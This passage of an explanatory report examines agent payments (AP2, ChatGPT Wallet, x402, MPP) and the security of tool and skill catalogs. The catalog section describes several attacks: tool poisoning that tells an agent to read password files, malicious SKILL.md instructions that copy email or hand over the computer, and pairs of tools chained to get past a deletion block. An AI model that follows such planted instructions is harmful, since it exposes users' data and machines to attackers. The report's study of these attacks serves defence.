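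AP2 also leaves gaps in the handling of disputes. The mandates and receipts together give a good record of what the person approved, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted. AP2 describes how to confirm that these documents belong together, but not how long companies must keep them, how others can obtain them, or how a bank or card network should use them to decide a dispute.

The documents could be hard to get, because the merchant and the shopping agent hold the checkout mandate, while the credential provider, processor and network may have only the payment mandate. If the runner complains about the wrong shoes, the card network has to ask the merchant or the agent's maker for the details, and either may prefer not to help. AP2's designers acknowledge that an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but they haven't defined one.

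The records would settle some complaints easily. If the shop sent blue shoes and the signed order lists red ones, the shop made the mistake. The records help less if the agent put the wrong size into the mandate and the runner approved it, because every signature is valid and every condition is met. The runner might be worse off for having signed, although the law decides who bears the loss.

### How card networks are preparing

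Mastercard has also contributed a related system to the FIDO Alliance, called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how companies create and share a person's consent, while Verifiable Intent provides the proof. A bank, a network and a merchant can each verify the part of the consent that concerns them without relying on the private logs of the company that made the agent. This would address one weakness of clicks, which is that the merchant often had the only detailed record of them.

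EMVCo, the card networks' joint technical body, manages the standards behind chip cards. It has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS, the framework would let those involved in a card payment look up what the consumer authorised. A dispute over the runner's shoes would be much easier to resolve if the bank could do this.

For now, the networks' most practical control is the payment token, a substitute card number. Under AP2, the credential provider can show the payment mandate to the card network and get back a token limited to that purchase, so a thief who steals the token can't do much with it. The token protects the card but doesn't ensure that the agent buys what the user asked for. Visa's method for recognising agents doesn't ensure this either, because it only concerns who is buying.

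### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, on 13 November 2026. Its agents, called dots, can assemble an order, but the user must approve every purchase. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), a user who has saved a card sees a summary of each order, with the goods, the full price and the chosen card, and confirms it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. OpenAI keeps a record of each approval.

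OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems. That is a major practical advantage over AP2's mandates, which merchants need new software to check. Users also keep their card's rewards and its protections in eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. The wallet is initially available only to adults in the US who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US card, so it will take time to learn how well people review their orders.

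The main difference between these arrangements is when the person gives approval:

| Arrangement | What the person approves | When |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | The items, total and card for each purchase | After the agent has assembled the order |
| AP2, human present | The final order and payment | After the agent has assembled the order |
| AP2, human not present | Conditions on the goods, seller, price and time | Before the order exists |
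| Stripe's sign-up software, with automatic confirmation | A payment method and a monthly cap for each supplier | Before the agent starts work |

With ChatGPT Wallet, the runner would see a size 8 in the order and could refuse it, if the shop includes the size in the description. With an AP2 mandate signed on Friday evening, the runner might notice the wrong size only when the shoes arrive. The advantage of AP2 is that the agent could buy the last pair at three in the morning.

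OpenAI may not keep its current approach for long, because it expects users eventually to delegate purchases to their agents within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A category limit could be much looser than AP2's list of product numbers. For example, an agent with permission to spend $120 on "sports equipment" could buy any sports item up to that price, such as a tennis racket.

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products in ChatGPT. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that the company soon moved away from this feature and by March had introduced a new way to find and compare products. OpenAI has now returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which also lets agents assemble the order.

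### Companies that refuse agents

Even with the buyer's consent, an agent can't make a purchase if the seller refuses to deal with agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines announced two days before the launch of ChatGPT Wallet that it would block agents from booking tickets, and, citing CNBC, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. The same article names the broker Schwab and the bank JPMorgan among the companies blocking AI agents.

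Blocking agents restores the old checkpoint, because the customer has to complete the purchase personally. But it is a crude measure, since it also stops agents that have clear permission and a valid means of payment. Companies may block agents for commercial as well as security reasons. For example, a retailer loses the chance to show advertisements and other products to customers who send agents. A block also works only if the company can recognise an agent, which many websites still do poorly.

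Some companies will unintentionally block legitimate purchases by agents. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may mistake these purchases for fraud, because many of the systems look for signs of automation. OpenAI has published guidance on letting its agents through firewalls and is working with several fraud-detection firms. If merchants simply relax their filters, thieves who use agents may benefit too. Passing on proof of the buyer's consent would give the filters a better signal than whether a person appears to be typing.

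### Whether to ask before every purchase

One argument for approving each purchase is that an order can meet a mandate's conditions and still be wrong. A person who sees the final order can notice that the size or address is wrong, or that they bought the same shoes yesterday. OpenAI presents its security check for every purchase as a new standard for safe payments by agents. The check also simplifies the evidence of consent, because nobody has to work out afterwards whether a general instruction covered a particular order.

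Approval fatigue is probably a smaller problem for household shopping than for programming. Research on approval prompts shows that programmers approve most requests and often miss dangerous ones, which gives some reason to doubt that shoppers will review purchases carefully. But shopping involves far fewer decisions. Reviewing 30 purchases a month at 20 seconds each would take ten minutes. A price and a picture of a shoe are also easier to judge than a computer command. Shoppers' attention could still fade, and a fingerprint proves that the user was there but not that they read the total.

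The better argument against approving each purchase is that the user may not be available in time. Google's example is an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale. If the agent has to wait until its user wakes up or leaves a meeting, the tickets may be gone, and the user gains little by delegating the purchase. Kaushik expects payments to become continuous processes that follow a person's rules, with consent given in advance. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, similarly calls for verifiable human authorisation and limits. Both work for FIDO, which is developing these standards, so they have an interest in the standards' success, but the timing problem is real.

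Consent in advance can also be more thoughtful. Someone who sets a price limit before seeing any offers makes one careful decision instead of several hurried ones, so they may resist a tempting but expensive pair of shoes better than someone looking at a "buy" button.

However, some of the purchases that need speed are hard to describe in advance. AP2's documentation gives the example of a person who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to check, but AP2 has no standard condition for "close to the main stage", so the agent would have to list every acceptable seat or ticket type beforehand. If it couldn't, the person would have to trust the agent's judgement or approve the tickets after all.

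Most people can use different approaches for different purchases. An agent could buy familiar, returnable goods from known shops under a mandate, and ask for approval when the seller is new, the price is unusually high or the purchase is final. AP2 already allows a merchant or credential provider to bring the buyer back when a condition is unclear. The runner could sensibly let the agent buy the listed shoes at any hour, but require a fingerprint if the delivery address isn't the runner's own.

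## Machine-to-machine payments without an account

Card fees make very small purchases impractical. Stripe's standard US fee for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents (*The Web4 Agent Economy*, 2026), so a seller who charged one cent would owe about 30 cents in fees. Yet one cent may be a sensible price for a single request to an online service. Suppose an online shop's application has to check that each customer's delivery address exists, and another company charges one cent per check. The shop's agent can use a payment protocol called x402 to pay for each check when it makes the request, without opening an account with that company.

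### How an x402 payment works

x402 payments use a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Nearly all of them use USDC, a dollar token from the company Circle. A blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together, records who owns the tokens. To pay, the agent needs a wallet, software that holds the secret key to an address on the blockchain.

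Web servers answer requests with numeric codes, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402, "Payment Required", dates from the 1990s, but websites rarely used it until Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, built x402 around it in May 2025. The address check would go like this:

1. The agent asks the service to check an address.
2. The service replies with code 402, its price, the token it accepts and the blockchain address to pay.
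3. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of one cent, and the agent repeats its request with the signed transfer attached.
4. The service sends the transfer to a facilitator, which confirms that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough money.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
6. The service returns the result and a confirmation of payment.

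All this takes a few seconds. The facilitator is optional, though Cloudflare recommends using one, and it never holds the money. Some services save time by delivering the result after step 4, before the payment has gone through.

In one respect, x402 is safer for the buyer than a saved card. Each signature covers a single transfer of a specific amount, as Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains, so the seller can't use it to charge the shop again next month. According to Coinbase, sellers can also ask the agent to authorise a maximum and then charge for what the agent used, which gives sellers more discretion.

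### Which checks disappear and which remain

| Check | Buying by card from a supplier | Paying with x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | The supplier collects the customer's details | None |
| Card issuer | The bank can refuse the payment or ask for a code | None |
| Chargeback | The buyer can ask the bank to reverse the payment | None |
| Source of the money | The bank knows its customer | Somebody has to fund the wallet |
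| Payment company | A processor handles the payment | A facilitator checks the signature and balance |
| Freezing | The bank can block the card | Circle can block an address from sending or receiving USDC |

The lack of a chargeback hardly matters if the address service takes one cent and returns nothing. It matters much more if the agent pays $50 for a dataset that turns out to be useless, because the shop has no bank to complain to and may not know who the seller is.

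Circle's power to freeze funds is a poor substitute. Circle can stop a known thief from spending a large balance only if the money is still there, and nobody will investigate a one-cent payment. TFTC, a Bitcoin news site, points out that these supposedly open payments rely on two trusted companies, Circle and Coinbase, which controls Base, the blockchain that carries many of the payments.

There is also no pause between the agent signing a payment and the facilitator submitting it. Hodge (2026) writes in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, that this leaves no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. That is true of the protocol, but a wallet can still apply checks before it signs.

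### The Machine Payments Protocol and agent wallets

Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026, with contributions from Visa. Dune, which sells blockchain data through MPP, says the protocol lets an agent open a session with a spending limit and then make many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each. The shop could authorise $5 once, and the agent could then make 500 address checks.

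MPP also supports ordinary money (OpenZeppelin, 2026), and Visa contributed a version for cards. A card payment brings the card issuer back into the process. MPP started small, handling about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

Cloudflare announced wallets for agents on 4 August 2026 (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). The owner will hold the main wallet and give each agent a separate one with an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes how a person could review unusually fast spending and decide whether to raise the limit. Agents can choose whether to identify themselves to sellers. As of 19 August, customers could reserve a wallet name but couldn't yet hold or send money, according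 to Cloudflare.

MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, scheduled its PayBox wallet for release on 28 July. Users connect it to Claude or ChatGPT and fund it from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. Roberts (2026) reports in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet* that users can, for example, limit it to purchases under $100 or have it notify them before each purchase. PayBox uses x402 and doesn't need MoonPay's permission for each transaction. This could make it harder for MoonPay to stop a fraudulent purchase, and Roberts found it unclear how PayBox would handle one.

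| System | Source of money | Limits | When a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 alone | Any funded wallet | The wallet's balance | When funding the wallet |
| MPP | Stablecoin or ordinary money, including cards | A limit for each session | When setting the limit |
| Cloudflare's planned wallets | The owner's main wallet | Allowance, approved sellers, maximum payment | When spending reaches a limit or looks unusual |
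| PayBox | A bank account or cryptocurrency | A maximum purchase | Before each purchase, if the user asks for notice |

### How many x402 payments are genuine

Companies often cite the number of x402 payments as evidence that agents already have their own economy. In July, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by examining payments on Base over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

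The payments were hard to identify because they aren't labeled on the blockchain. Other software uses the same kind of signed transfer, and the exchange with code 402 happens off the blockchain. Ling and colleagues therefore counted a signed USDC transfer only if one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44,121,383.81, an average of about 32 cents. Without the facilitator requirement, the total would have been $772 million. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) omits that requirement and treats its result as an upper bound.

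It was harder still to tell which payments were genuine. Investigators often recognise fake trading by its regular timing, identical amounts and common source of money, but honest agents can show all of these signs. They run automatically and pay fixed prices, and one company may fund hundreds of them. Ling and colleagues instead asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group. They linked wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had addresses with a pattern too unlikely to be a coincidence, then sorted the payments into three categories:

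| Category | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or money circulates in a group and never leaves | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to a linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payment goes outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

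Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to the group's own address. About 98% of the money went back to the wallet that had funded the group, so the payments cost the group only $6,917.

Inflating the payment count is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. It can also move a service up public rankings, which list services by number of payments. The number of payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, although some large groups were winding down at about the same time.

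Internal payments aren't necessarily fake, since a company that manages wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intentions. Their result also depends on their grouping rules, and the combined share of fictitious and internal payments could fall from 85% to 72% if they exclude groups with only one sign of a link.

Estimates of the value of independent payments range from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The higher figure includes everything except the fictitious payments. The lower one includes only unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's public catalog, so it misses payments to genuine services that aren't listed. The true value could be even lower than $187,861, because some of those buyers may have undetected links to the sellers.

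Few of the advertised services earned much. The catalog's 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base used only 811 payment addresses. Of these addresses, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10 in total. Two sources produced 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, only 474 replied with a request for payment.

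### Later counts

More recent data also give little support to claims of a large agent economy, because a higher count of payments doesn't show that more of them are genuine. In October 2026, the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis put the number of agent payments on Base at more than 138 million. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) presented this figure as a sign of a rapidly maturing field.

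In September, Hodge estimated how much of the money came from agents. Known facilitators had handled about $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. About half remained after he removed self-payments, concentrated flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that remainder, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The true amount could be higher, because Hodge's test classifies payers that always pay the same price as ordinary scripts. The test would exclude the shop's agent if the agent bought only one-cent address checks.

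Totals can also overstate x402 use. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers August on five blockchains, but it counts every payment that uses the same type of signature as x402. A single service that moves money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the value.

Bitquery also found some evidence of regular trade among the busiest sellers. The median seller on Base earned only $2.50 that month, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment in August. But of the 95 sellers with at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still receiving payments in August. Some of these payments may be circular flows like those Ling and colleagues found, but the figures are consistent with a small core of services with steady customers.

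### Guarantees that security researchers found broken

x402 could grow quickly, because Google, Amazon, Cloudflare and Stripe have all built support for it into their products. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, tested whether it keeps five guarantees that buyers and sellers rely on. They found violations of all five:

| Guarantee | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|
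| The seller delivers only against a confirmed payment | Sellers' own arrangements |
| The payment covers the price | The protocol and sellers' pricing |
| A payment buys only the item it was for | The protocol |
| Each signed payment counts once | Software kits |
| Costly work starts only when the money is confirmed or locked | The protocol and sellers' own arrangements |

The source of a fault determines who can fix it. A seller can fix a fault in its own setup, but a fault in the protocol affects everyone who follows it.

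Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, reached similar conclusions after running more than 25,000 test payments and auditing three software kits and four live services. They found that a buyer could get a service without paying, or pay without getting it. When test sellers delivered before the payment was final, up to 5.2% of deliveries went unpaid, even with an honest facilitator.

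Sellers bear most of these losses, but a buyer who pays and receives nothing is worse off than a card customer because there is no chargeback. An agent might also respond to the failed purchase by paying again.

Many of the repairs are simple. A seller can wait until the payment is final before delivering, and can record which item each payment bought so that nobody can use the same payment twice. Li and colleagues prove that, with an honest facilitator, waiting makes an unpaid delivery no more likely than a reversal of the blockchain. But the buyer gets the result later, and some sellers may not accept that delay for a one-cent service.

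AI services are harder to price because some models do a lot of hidden reasoning before they give a short answer. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* proves that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest customers and fully protect the seller from customers who drive up the hidden work.

### What it would cost to approve each payment

A person could approve every payment before the wallet signs it, but the review would often cost more than the purchase. Ten seconds of work by somebody paid $30 an hour costs about 8 cents:

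| Payment | Cost of review as a share of the payment |
|---|---|
| One cent | 833% |
| 32 cents, the mean in the study by Ling and colleagues | 26% |
| 63 cents, the mean for unattributed payments | 13% |
| $10 added to a wallet | 0.8% |

If a bad payment loses only the amount paid, reviewing 32-cent payments is worthwhile only if the reviewer rightly stops more than a quarter of them. Most payments are much smaller than the mean. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) cites Chainalysis's finding that 87% of payments on Base were between 0.01 and 10 cents. Approving a thousand address checks one by one would take almost three hours and cost $83, while the checks would cost $10.

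A person could instead review only the larger payments. Payments of $1 or more make up 95% of the value on Base, according to Chainalysis figures reported by TFTC. At most 13% of payments are that large, since 87% are 10 cents or less. Requiring approval for payments of $1 or more would therefore cover nearly all the money with far fewer interruptions, though a dishonest seller could avoid review by splitting a large charge into small ones.

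Price is a poor guide to other kinds of harm, though. An agent could send the shop's whole customer list to an unknown service in a one-cent request. A rule about what data the agent may send would help more here than any spending limit.

### Wallet limits

A prepaid wallet can enforce a shared budget, which narrowed access tokens can't do. Any number of subagents can use the wallet, but together they can't spend more than it holds, because the blockchain prevents the same money from being transferred twice.

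This protection disappears if the wallet refills itself automatically from a bank account. Even a fixed balance can run out quickly. Bitquery found a wallet that had made about three payments a second for 52 days. At that rate, an agent paying one cent each time would empty a $10 wallet in under six minutes, probably before the owner noticed. A limit of $1 an hour would give the owner more time to intervene. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that Amazon has added budget and time controls to its system for agent payments.

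Unlike a mandate for a card purchase, an allowance doesn't describe the goods, so the agent could spend the entire $10 checking the same address a thousand times.

### Approved sellers

A list of approved recipients gives better protection against a hijacked agent, since the wallet won't pay an attacker's address. But it also makes x402 much less useful. Papper promotes Cloudflare's wallets as a way for agents to explore "dozens or hundreds of services" and find the best one, which they can't do if the owner has to approve each seller first.

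A compromise would be to let the agent spend a few cents with any seller and more with those on the list. Most small sellers disappear within a month, but keeping the list up to date looks manageable. Bitquery found only about 1,300 sellers on Base that received ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still active in August. However, some payments go through an intermediary that serves many sellers, and approving its address could let the agent pay all of them.

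### Screening by facilitators

Facilitators are well placed to screen payments because they handle each one before it reaches the blockchain. They could refuse payments involving addresses linked to theft, or delay payments from a wallet that suddenly starts paying hundreds of new sellers. Screening by a few companies could cover much of the market. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports that three facilitators handled 71% of x402 transactions. Circle can also verify and settle batches of x402 payments itself, so the same company can check payments and freeze funds.

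But the seller chooses the facilitator, so a dishonest seller can pick one that doesn't screen, or use none at all. Some facilitators are also hard to hold to any standard. Bitquery traced nine in ten of the payments it counted on Base in August to 20 wallets funded from a single source, and couldn't identify their owner. Screening must also be very cheap, since network fees already take about a fifth of a typical payment on Base.

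Cloudflare's service for sellers could perform a similar check. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, says the service verifies payments on Cloudflare's network before requests reach the seller's server. A small seller could then rely on Cloudflare to fix many of the security faults, but a mistake by Cloudflare would affect every seller that uses the service.

Neither kind of screening gives the buyer a way to get money back. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable stablecoin payments for goods that arrive later. One checkout system on Base already holds payments in escrow, so the seller doesn't receive the money immediately. Bitquery counted 70 refunds among about 168,500 payments through it in August. Refunds may be rare because most buyers were satisfied, or because agents that don't check what they receive don't ask for refunds.

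### Identity checks when someone funds a wallet

Checking identity when money enters a wallet costs far less than checking it at every purchase. A $2 check spread over 10,000 payments adds only 0.02 cents to each. A bank that funds a PayBox wallet, for example, has already checked its customer's identity.

Such a check can help investigators afterwards. The three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times first received money from the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Gate. Ling and colleagues could see only addresses, but an exchange that had verified its customers could tell the police whose accounts the money came from.

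The seller learns none of this from an ordinary x402 payment. The owner of a verified wallet can also send USDC to any number of new wallets, including other people's, and the exchange can't tell who controls them. An identity check at funding works best if the company that does it also manages the agents' wallets, as Cloudflare plans to do, because the company can then connect each payment to the account that supplied the money.

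## Catalogs where agents choose tools and services

Before an agent can use or pay for a service, someone or something has to choose it. Larger companies deliberately made that choice a checkpoint, called procurement. An employee who wanted new software filed a request explaining why. The security team asked what data the software could reach, lawyers read the contract, and someone with administrator rights installed it. This could take months, and staff sometimes worked around it, but it meant that several people looked at a supplier before its software had access to the company's data.

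A company's security team might check a supplier, and the owner of a small shop without such a team would at least visit the supplier's website and might notice something wrong. An agent that takes its tools from a catalog can skip both checks. Stripe's catalog has a few dozen suppliers, but open catalogs are far larger. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 238,180 different "skills" for agents by March 2026, about five months after the format appeared in Claude Code.

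### How an agent adds a tool

Most open catalogs list MCP servers or skills. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol. It can run on the user's computer or the publisher's. A skill is a folder with a document of instructions, named SKILL.md, and often some scripts. Suppose the shop's agent needs to turn orders into PDF invoices:

1. The agent searches a catalog and reads the names and descriptions of the entries.
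2. It picks one that seems to fit the task.
3. Its software connects to the MCP server, or copies the skill's folder onto the computer.
4. An MCP server sends a description of each tool, which the software adds to the text the model reads. With a skill, the agent sees a short description first and loads the full instructions when a task seems to need them.
5. The agent calls the tool or follows the instructions, and reads whatever comes back.

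In many products a person still does the first three steps but sees little. Pandey and colleagues note that a user installing a skill has to approve only the copying of the folder. After that, the agent decides when to use the skill.

A catalog description can win business for a bad service. In tests modelled on the x402 catalog, Li and colleagues found that agents chose one server with carefully written details 71.8% of the time. A description can also change what the agent does, for example by including an instruction to read a password file before making an invoice. A person would find that instruction strange, but a model may follow it. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

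Skills make the problem harder because an agent is supposed to follow their instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 84.2% of the flaws in malicious skills were in the SKILL.md document, and only 8.5% were in program code. One skill for sending email secretly copied every message to an attacker. Another, named "math-calculator", gave an attacker control of the user's computer.

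Phone app stores faced a similar problem. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, and although reviewers miss some malware, the phone adds a second layer of protection. For example, an app can read the user's contacts only if the user allows it. A skill has no such limit of its own and can use whatever files, passwords and internet access the agent already has. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can therefore act through the accounts the agent is signed in to.

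### Who can list a tool

| Catalog | Who can list | Check before listing | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Anyone who controls the GitHub account or web domain in the entry's name | Control of the name and the software package | The registry removes malware, spam, illegal content and completely broken servers |
| Anthropic's MCP directory | Developers whose servers Anthropic accepts | Anthropic decides | Anthropic can remove a server at any time |
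| ClawHub | In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old | Automatic scans, according to its operators | ClawHub's moderators |
| skillsmp | Nobody applies, because the site collects skills from public GitHub pages | None in January 2026 | The site, after a report |
| Cloud marketplaces | Companies that register as sellers | The marketplace reviews sellers and products | The marketplace or the seller |

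The official MCP registry mainly checks names. Under its publishing rules, which Glama (2026) reproduces, a company that wants to list "com.example/server" must prove that it owns example.com. It must also control the software package that the entry points to, and the package must come from a trusted public source. These checks don't show what the software does. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and doesn't include serious security flaws among the grounds for removal. The registry is still in preview, although Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* lists Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft among its backers.

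AI companies' own directories are closer to app stores. Under its directory terms, Anthropic doesn't have to list any server, and developers must follow its quality and security standards, accept reports of security flaws and investigate them with reasonable care. Some bad entries still get into these directories. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 755,297 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for others) in OpenAI's GPT Store, which found that 2,051, or 0.27%, broke OpenAI's policies. Custom GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so a bad one can do less damage than a skill on the user's own computer.

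ClawHub is the main catalog of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Accounts differ on whether it checks skills before publishing them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), co-written by ClawHub's operators, describes scans that a skill must go through before it appears. Pandey and colleagues found no mention of a mandatory pre-publication review in ClawHub's documentation. *SkillProbe* (March 2026) describes scans after publication, so ClawHub may have moved them to before publication in the spring without updating its documentation.

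Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's keep more of traditional procurement than the other catalogs do. Sellers register as businesses, buyers accept a contract for each product, and a company's administrator can restrict staff to approved products. These marketplaces suit companies that already buy their computing there, but a hobbyist with a useful free tool has little reason to list it.

### Malicious skills

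Koi (2026), a security company, found the first large wave of malicious skills on ClawHub in early February 2026. It examined all 2,857 skills then on the site and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these included instructions to install a fake prerequisite, which was a program that steals passwords and other data from Apple computers. By 16 February, the site had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. Some of the new ones were disguised as security scanners.

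*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old account to carry out the attack. The security company Antiy traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's even though it came earlier, so the two companies evidently counted differently. A third company, Bitdefender, found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious. All three sell security products, and high counts help sales, but nobody seriously disputes that the attack happened.

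Later and larger studies found much lower rates:

| Study | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, early February 2026 | Koi's own judgement | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* (2026) | About 150,000 in seven catalogs | Flagged by software, then confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
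| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | ClawHub's automatic verdict | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on skillsmp and ClawHub, July and August 2026 | A score from an AI model | 3.3%, plus 2.1% suspicious |

Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Liu and colleagues first searched the skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 that had them. They ran each one in an isolated environment with fake passwords and watched whether it tried to send the passwords anywhere. Of the 762 that did something suspicious, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half from a single attacker. The two catalogs later removed all 157.

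This method rarely flags an innocent publisher, but it misses attacks that start later. When Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates by hand, 1.9% turned out to be attacks that needed several sessions to work. At that rate, the full set would contain nearly 80 more. Most of the other candidates they reviewed contained code that the one-minute test hadn't activated.

Pandey and colleagues used a looser definition. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools openly offered as such, which a security tester might want. Some of the team work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner. People had not finished checking the flagged entries, and the sample leaves out the most and least popular skills.

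These studies suggest that between a few in a thousand and a few in a hundred skills are malicious, and more than one in ten can be in a new catalog with weak checks. An agent's chance of picking a malicious skill could be higher than either figure. In the ClawHub attack, publishers copied the names of popular skills and inflated the copies' download counts and ratings so that they appeared above the real ones.

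### Careless tools

Many more tools are unsafe because their developers made mistakes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills in December 2025, and 26.1% had at least one pattern that could make them vulnerable. Liu and colleagues object that such patterns don't show whether the risky code came from an attacker or a careless developer, or whether it ever runs.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, tested how accurate pattern searches are. He collected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353. The scanner reported a high-severity weakness in 11.1% of those. Kraishan then checked a sample of the reports by hand. Only 17% of the sampled reports of command injection, which lets an outsider run their own commands, were correct. After correcting for such errors, he estimated that about 7.6% of servers had a high-severity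 weakness. Most of these accepted connections from the network without checking who was connecting. The correction is rough because one person did all the checking.

Kraishan found no openly poisoned tool descriptions in the 14,353 servers, though disguised ones could have escaped the scanner. Tool poisoning gets much of the attention in security research, but the registry's measurable problem is servers that don't restrict access.

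Two harmless tools can also be dangerous together. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks deletion commands. An attacker can have the agent write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file, because the second tool checks the command it receives but not the file's contents. The researchers analysed 10,121 MCP servers and got 27,123 reports of flaws, of which 31% involved a combination of tools. They tested 150 reports by hand and confirmed 124. A procurement team that approved each tool separately would miss these combinations.

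*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 24 confirmed MCP flaws in public vulnerability records up to February 2026, most of them rated critical or high. An attacker who finds such a flaw in a careless but honest developer's server can do as much harm as one who publishes a malicious server.

### Tools that change after somebody has checked them

A tool can change after it has been reviewed. Of the 8,900 servers in the MCP registry with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, software package or address between versions, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping their name, according to Kraishan. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a hostile takeover would look the same, and an agent that already uses the server gets no warning.

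The registry doesn't allow changes to the record for a published version of a server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the record leaves out the definitions of the server's tools, so a publisher can rewrite a tool's instructions to the agent without changing anything in the registry.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. *Exposed by Design* (2026) checked 464 live MCP servers again after about three days and could not reach 193 of them.

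Older stores had the same weakness. A study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, cited by Koc and colleagues, found that developers could change how a skill worked after Amazon approved it.

### Verified publishers

A catalog can require publishers to prove who they are. The MCP registry requires them to prove they control a domain or GitHub account, which takes an honest developer a few minutes. This stops a stranger from publishing under a known company's name, but the stranger can still register a similar name, and a real company can still publish a carelessly built server. One of ClawHub's suspicious entries was a television remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It was genuine, but it could also take commands through Telegram without clear access control, and its description didn't properly disclose this.

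Stricter proof, such as an identity document, would probably deter mass publishing. It would also put off hobbyists who want to stay anonymous, and they write many of the free tools. Limiting how many skills new accounts can publish could be less of a burden. At five a week, the ClawHub account with 677 malicious skills would have needed more than two and a half years to publish them. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but they would have needed about 136 to publish the same number in a week.

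A server's popularity is a poor substitute for verifying it. Kraishan found no useful correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of flaws. The most popular tenth of servers had somewhat fewer serious weaknesses than the least popular tenth, but the groups in between followed no clear order.

### Signed and version-locked entries

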